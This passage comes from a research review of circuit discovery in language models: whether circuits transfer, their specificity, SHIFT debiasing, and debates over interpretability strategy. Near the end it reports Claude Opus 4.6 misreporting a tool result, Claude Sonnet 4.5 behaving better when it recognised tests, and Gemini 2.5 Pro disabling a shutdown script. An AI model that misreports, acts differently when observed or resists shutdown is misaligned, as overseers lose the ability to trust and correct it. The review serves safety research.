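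The claim that the model itself contains several independent routes goes further. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. Their ablations suggest otherwise, because removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to below 0.5%. Chen and colleagues' subgraphs also failed this ablation test. Backup heads show that a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but neither study found two complete subgraphs that each keep working when the other is removed.

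## Whether a subgraph carries over to other prompts, tasks and models

Makou and colleagues' copying circuits mostly kept working when the words changed from rare to common. This was a mild test because every prompt had the same layout. Researchers usually hope a circuit will explain a task however the prompt is worded, and they may also want it to help explain related tasks or the same task in other models.

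### Two tasks in one circuit

Most searches average each edge's score over all the prompts and return one circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed that this can go wrong by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt might put some medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains, and the model should answer "medicine". They ran EAP-IG on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

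| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to solve the two tasks in different ways. But the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does well on both, and its scores alone don't show that it contains two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

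Suppose, for example, that an edge has an effect of 1 on every addition prompt and none on entity binding. In an even mixture of the two tasks, its average effect is 0.5, which may still put it in the top 5%. The same is true of edges that matter only for entity binding, so the search keeps both kinds. If only one prompt in twenty were an addition problem, the average would be 0.05, and the search might drop the edge. In GPT-2 small, the researchers mixed name-completion prompts with repeated sequences. The resulting circuit matched a dedicated name-completion circuit once name completion made up 40% of the prompts.

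These circuits also have plenty of room for two mechanisms, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000. With plain EAP, however, two of nine task pairs didn't show the mixing effect, and in one of these the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether the same thing could happen within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of people in the sentence or the order of their names. For each pair of variants, they tested the circuit found on one variant on the other, in both directions. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain.

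| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The most striking case comes from Qwen2.5 7B, with prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the last box, the circuit found on such questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit scored 1.22, while the first-box circuit scored 0.80 according to the paper's table and 0.93 according to its text.

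A one-way result like this could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. The researchers therefore treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of the seven, one in each model, come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X".

Some of the one-way failures are less serious than they sound, because a circuit that scores poorly on its own prompts can fail on others with only a small drop in score. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sentences that name the indirect object first scored 0.59 on those sentences and 0.52 on sentences that name the subject first. This counts as a failure because the subject-first circuit scored 0.85 on the subject-first sentences. On the indirect-object-first sentences, the subject-first circuit scored 0.55, nearly as well as the circuit found for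 them. Franco and colleagues had found two families of name circuits in GPT-2, split by name order, and this small difference makes it less likely that the families are separate mechanisms.

The noise allowance also covers only the choice of test prompts, not variation in the search. Two searches on separate halves of the same variant's prompts gave circuits with an edge overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was only slightly lower, at 0.55, for pairs that transferred one way, and was 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

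How well a circuit carries over also depends on the search method. The GPT-2 circuit that scored −0.62 on three-person sentences was found with EAP. With EAP-IG, the two-person circuit scored 0.73 on its own sentences and 0.42 on three-person ones, where even the circuit found on three-person sentences scored only 0.56. So the EAP-IG circuit's performance doesn't collapse when the number of people changes, though it still drops considerably.

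A model can also reuse a circuit and add to it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested the original name circuit on altered prompts, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) summarises that result as reuse of the circuit with additional input edges.

### Grouping prompts before the search

To stop a search from blending mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first:

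1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score.
3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt and use a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways. In four of these pairs, circuits from the resulting groups showed a clear split in which prompts they explained, and in a fifth the split was weaker. Random groups produced a split in two pairs.

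For the other pairs, grouping wasn't consistently better than dividing the prompts at random. The researchers also told the algorithm how many variants to look for within each task, a number that someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know. They present the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) measures how consistent a model's circuit is across subtasks and reports that this consistency can predict some aspects of how well the model generalises. Prompting the model to reason step by step can make its circuits more consistent.

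### Heads that serve two tasks

If a model handled every task in its own way, having a circuit for each one would be little better than having the whole model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for evidence against this in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. They compared name completion with a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Path patching pointed to similar steps in both tasks:

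1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, such as "John" or "pencil".
2. Other heads bring this information to the last token. For names, inhibition heads signal which name to avoid. For colours, "content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about.
3. Mover heads copy the chosen name or colour.

The two circuits contain 32 distinct attention heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. The count excludes MLP blocks. Circuits don't always overlap this much, since the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares almost no heads with the name circuit.

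GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The gain is unsurprising, because the intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong. But the mover heads then paid less attention to those colours, as expected from the name circuit, so the connection between inhibition and mover heads works for colours too, even though the model normally makes poor use of it.

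### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks might share heads because they use the same method, or because nearly every task needs those heads. Li and Subramani designed their experiments to tell these apart. They searched each of 1,000 prompts per task separately and took the top 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, *S*, contains every node that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measure consistency by reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to *S*:

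$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 24 nodes and 21 of them are in *S*, reuse for that prompt is 87.5%. For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task *A* loses when the researchers remove task *B*'s circuit. With *k* tasks in total, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

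Suppose performance on addition falls by 60 points when addition's own circuit is removed, and by an average of 55 points when another task's circuit is removed. The gap is then 5 points, so removing almost any of the circuits would have done about the same damage.

The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science exam questions. The table gives median reuse and average gaps across five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

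| Nodes | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but removing one hurts performance on other tasks about as much as on its own. Removing a neuron circuit hurts performance on its own task much more than on others, but few of the same neurons recur across that task's prompts. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced the same contrast.

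EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks may partly explain why its circuits lack specificity. On addition, its circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block should ruin most tasks, whichever task was used to find the circuit. RelP selects more heads in the two Gemma models, and the gap rises to about 13 points in those models but stays near zero in the other three. The tendency to select MLP blocks therefore can't be the whole explanation.

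Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. For addition, these components were fairly specific, and removing them cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing them damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more. This is consistent with the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, but it makes high overlap weaker evidence of a shared method, because unrelated tasks can also overlap heavily.

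The "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic would roughly predict the low reuse of neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 matters for only some sums, so it may appear in fewer than half of the prompts' circuits.

In Gemma 2 2B, learned features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in that model and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The one clear advantage of feature circuits was that they contained about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

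A circuit built only from features that recur across prompts can leave out features the model needs, as it does in name completion. When the researchers removed the 256 features that at least half of the prompts shared, the model still got every name right. But when they removed each prompt's own most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

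The search method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average node overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Circuits for different tasks are therefore hard to compare unless the same method produced both, and even then much of the overlap may come from the method.

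Low specificity isn't necessarily a fault. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour parts that support many behaviours, and that this reuse could help models generalise. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, while the other two attend to relevant words whatever the task. These shared parts may be worth studying, though studying them would reveal little about how the model does addition in particular.

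It can also be hard to tell which step two tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* found that heads selected on symbolic prompts still had an effect on natural-language versions. But both versions required a yes or no answer, so the heads might have been handling the answer format instead of the evidence.

### The same circuit during training and at other sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked how the Pythia models performed four simple tasks during training, which covered 300 billion tokens per model. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

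Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, around the time the models learned to complete names. However, the heads that moved names could change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began moving names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance stayed about the same.

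To see whether the method had changed along with the heads, the researchers divided the name circuit into three steps. At each step, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating everything that could feed into the same place. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% at the final step. These shares stayed fairly stable through training and were also high in the larger models. This is evidence that the main steps persisted, but a share just above half leaves room for other routes, which may have changed.

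The circuits differed in some details. The 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate-token heads, but the larger ones did. In all of them, heads that suppress repeated words helped by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the right name's. Merullo and colleagues found a helpful suppression head in GPT-2 Medium too, so GPT-2 small may be the exception. Larger models tended to have more nodes in their circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

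Tigges and colleagues take these results as a sign that studying small models can teach us about larger ones. But all the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and the researchers checked the steps in detail only for name completion.

### Retrained copies and other families

Even models that differ only in their random starting weights may not develop the same attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of many small transformers and five of each version of GPT-2 small. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, these matches had an average similarity of 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth.

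Middle-layer heads were the least stable, especially on longer prompts. A training method with a different form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads considerably more stable. These results concern individual heads, and two copies of a model could still carry out the same steps by dividing the work differently among their heads. Simple heads seem more predictable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads formed at roughly the same point in training in each copy of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

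Models from different families may be harder to compare. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied three models of about a billion parameters and found that their circuits for multi-step tasks differed between architectures. The models' induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training, close to the timing in Pythia. So models may acquire similar basic heads early but combine them differently. For facts, causal tracing similarly pointed to the same general site in several families, but at different depths.

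*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports more agreement. On modular arithmetic, its circuits had an edge overlap of 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama, and 0.82 between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. These figures are surprisingly high, given that Méloux and colleagues' repeated searches of the same model averaged 0.56. The method first pairs features whose activations are correlated across the two models, which may partly explain the high overlap, since the result depends heavily on the pairing.

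### Predicting a larger model's circuit

A more practical test is whether a small model's circuit can predict which parts matter in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a matrix *W* to make this prediction. If $s_{\text{small}}$ lists the importance of each head and MLP block in the small model, the predicted scores for the large one are

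$$\hat s_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\, W$$

Training adjusts *W* so that keeping the high-scoring parts of the large model preserves its predictions. In the strictest test, the researchers trained *W* on five tasks and used it on a sixth. The table shows the results for predicting circuits in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from the 1-billion-parameter one. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

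| Task | Random mapping | Search on the large model | Prediction from the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The predictions compared well with the direct search, but on three of the six tasks that search did little or no better than a random mapping. Every held-out task except name completion also had a close relative in training. For example, *W* was fitted with subtraction before predicting addition, and with one set of science questions before predicting the other. On name completion, the prediction scored only 0.06 above random. Predictions were also weaker when the two models differed more in size, and much weaker in the Qwen2.5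 family.

Shao and colleagues note that most circuit searches use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, although one study recovered mechanisms in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of the models they deploy, but the open model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Its total size is more than 80 times that of the Llama model in Rai and colleagues' experiments, and over 200 times that of the largest Pythia model in which Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits.

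Task difficulty may matter as well as model size. Researchers chose most of these tasks because small models can do them, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Two large models could then use the same algorithm to complete a name and still solve a difficult problem in quite different ways.

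## What small subgraphs would give interpretability

Elhage and colleagues hoped to turn a transformer's computations into something like readable source code, as programmers do with compiled programs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) cites their reason, which was that this might explain current models' safety problems and help anticipate those of future models.

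A person could read a small subgraph, and engineers could change it without disturbing the rest of the model. Researchers could use it to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. A company could also cite it as evidence about a system, for example where the law requires decisions to be explainable, a case Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised. These uses depend on different claims about the subgraph.

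| Use | Claims it needs most | What can go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reading how the model does a task | Sufficiency | The description leaves out much of the computation |
| Changing a behaviour | Necessity and specificity | The behaviour survives, or others change too |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Sufficiency and transfer | Predictions hold only for prompts like those in the search |
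| Citing the circuit as evidence | Sufficiency, transfer and uniqueness | Another analyst finds a different circuit and reports something else |

It's often hard to make a circuit both readable and sufficient. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted to label every node in a circuit for choosing the verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", so they kept it to 86 nodes. Its faithfulness was only 0.21.

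Even a partial circuit can show something that the behaviour alone doesn't. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports two mechanisms in one group of texts where Pythia-70M predicts "to". One feature promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another promotes it after the object of a verb or preposition.

A subgraph doesn't have to be the only one that works to be useful for changing a behaviour. If removing some features stops an unwanted behaviour and does no other harm, it doesn't matter whether removing a different set would have worked too.

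### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

Marks and colleagues tested this use with a method called SHIFT. A classifier had to tell from a biography whether its subject was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning profession or gender, and the labels didn't show which one the researchers wanted.

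They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to predict people's professions from their biographies, and found a circuit of 67 features behind its correct answers. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promoted feminine words in biographies of women, and set them to zero. In a second version, they then trained the classifier further on the same data.

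The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of answers that agree with a classifier using gender alone, so 50% means no overall reliance on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
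| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures imply that the original classifier was right about roughly 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and further training, these rates were about 95% and 91%.

This is a clear practical success, because the researchers measured the result with labels they hadn't used to make the edit. Their judgement in choosing features was also good, since accuracy on professions was again 88.5% when they instead used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for the reliance on gender.

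Removing 55 neurons picked with those labels gave only 75.5%. But this comparison may understate what neurons can do, because the researchers counted any single coordinate of a layer's activations as a neuron. Later work found much smaller circuits by measuring MLP neurons before their outputs mix.

Gender is also an easy signal to recognise in a list of features, but a person might miss a subtler one. An unwanted signal could also remain in the 1–15% of the activation variance that the autoencoders left unexplained.

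### Whether two analysts would report the same thing

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's "general logic". Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a model if they used the same software with different reasonable settings.

The test used name completion in GPT-2 small and varied the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of options. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold.

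The other 7,561 combinations each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a standard statement. The statement said whether the circuit was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of the *N* analyses give statement *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", *F* is 1 − (30 + 12) / 90, or 53%. In the experiment, *F* was 73.2%, and the maximum for nine possible statements is about 89%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" had 28.5%.

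| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Analyses with the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| All analyses, with size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with size left out of the statement | 38.2% |

Much of the difference between the circuits is therefore a difference in size. At a fixed size, the circuits are more stable than random ones, so the searches find some real information about the model. But more than a quarter of pairs still differ in which layers matter most.

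The 73.2% figure probably overstates how much competent analysts would disagree. About a third of the 7,561 circuits have only ten edges, and at the smallest sizes accuracy was about 51%, close to guessing between two names. A careful analyst would be unlikely to report such a circuit. Some of the analyses were also testing different claims, since more than half of the circuits came from measuring how much damage removing the circuit does, and only 12% from measuring whether the circuit is sufficient.

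The statements also describe where the computation happens, not how it works. Mahale considers "early layers" and "late layers" contradictory, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues found runs from duplicate-token heads in early layers to name movers in late ones. Two analysts could emphasise different ends of this circuit and still agree that the model detects the repeated name.

The circuits didn't behave alike, though. Two circuits succeeded on the same examples barely more often than expected by chance, given each one's accuracy. Poor circuits would also produce this result, but it held even at circuit sizes where accuracy was about 95%. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits had looked more interchangeable.

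The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not been run when the paper appeared. Its proposed rule for regulators seems useful whatever the replication finds. An analyst would list the defensible settings, run them all, and file a statement only if at least, say, 80% of the results support it. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which setting is correct.

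### A circuit in a safety assessment

In February 2026, Anthropic used circuit evidence in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest large model. Testers had found that the model sometimes misreported the output of a tool it had called. In one case the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491.

Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether Claude meant to deceive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that an attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation. Claude had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 91" from that computation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

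The graph doesn't show that Claude was entirely honest. Features for deception and mistakes became active just after Claude gave the wrong report, and other methods also suggested that it then recognised the report as false. Anthropic concluded that Claude hadn't inserted the number to deceive, but came to interpret its own behaviour as misleading.

Here the graph only has to explain one output, so it needs less evidence than a claim about how Claude handles tools in general. But to rule out a motive, the graph has to include everything important, and attribution graphs leave out a lot. Anthropic doesn't describe changing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether Claude would then report 492. The graph's explanation is plausible but would be stronger with such a test.

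The same assessment also used tools that don't trace circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. On Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the activations encoded a belief that the model was being tested but the output didn't mention it.

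### Whether the sparsity is in the model or the search

A model might use nearly all of its heads on every prompt, and a search might return a small subgraph only because researchers set it up to find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 edges each add 0.01 to the logit difference, for a total of 10. Any ten of them add up to 0.1, which is above zero, so a circuit with 1% of the edges gets the right answer. Judged by accuracy, the model has a tiny circuit, even though every edge contributes equally. But that circuit's faithfulness is only 0.01, and reaching 0.85 would take 850 edges.

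High faithfulness doesn't fully answer the objection either, because a learned mask can assemble a computation that the model wasn't using, as Drori's nonsense pronoun task showed. The problem extends beyond circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that several kinds of interpretability method can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for chance results, and so found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

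Some evidence for sparsity doesn't depend on a circuit search. Goodfire's researchers could remove most of the neuron activations in a large Qwen model without raising the loss much. Superposition also gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this, because it works well only when few concepts are active at once.

Li and Subramani found that the neurons a model uses can change from one prompt to the next. A model can therefore use only a few neurons on each prompt, even when no small set of neurons explains the whole task.

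### Whether to keep betting on circuits

OpenAI proposes to train models to be sparse, and calls this "a very ambitious bet". It considers reading a model's written reasoning more useful today, but thinks this might stop working. Mechanistic interpretability could rely on fewer assumptions. OpenAI hopes to list the patterns that recur in sparse models' circuits and use them to guide investigations of frontier models.

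Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress towards that goal has disappointed them. They list self-repair, the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders and the complexity of models that use tools among the obstacles. They also see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use. Their view carries some weight because the team includes Arthur Conmy, who co-developed ACDC, and Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the study of unreliable faithfulness scores.

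Some interpretability researchers now start with a safety problem and try the simplest method first. One of their examples comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

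In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made the priority clear, the model always complied.

Nanda and colleagues want some work on circuits to continue, but they want to judge it by its results on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SHIFT is the kind of result they ask for, and they later supervised a project on a similar problem. The project removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning so that the model wouldn't learn a misleading cue present in all its training data.

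In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some basic research, but it doesn't show that circuits are the right subject for it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further a few months earlier. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out rare cases, where many of the risks lie. They prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons.

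The argument about length is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour. A paragraph is enough to describe the circuit that closes a string with the right quote mark. But the concern about rare cases matches what happened on the name task, where a circuit with a good average score produced the wrong name in some sentences about kisses and necklaces.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". SHIFT was already a small counterexample. Their stronger evidence is a study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in which months of work produced a partial explanation that held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

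Cammarata is much more optimistic and thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale. Chris Potts of Stanford University called this little more than a hunch, as newsroomamerica.com reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also cited in that article, thinks the field understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

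On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why models misbehaved in particular incidents.

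Lindsey also reports that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this trend continues, reading a model's written reasoning, which worked so well on Gemini, will reveal less, and researchers will need to look inside models more often.

Researchers may not need circuits to detect harmful text, steer models or find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did all three using individual neurons, without mapping the connections between them. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
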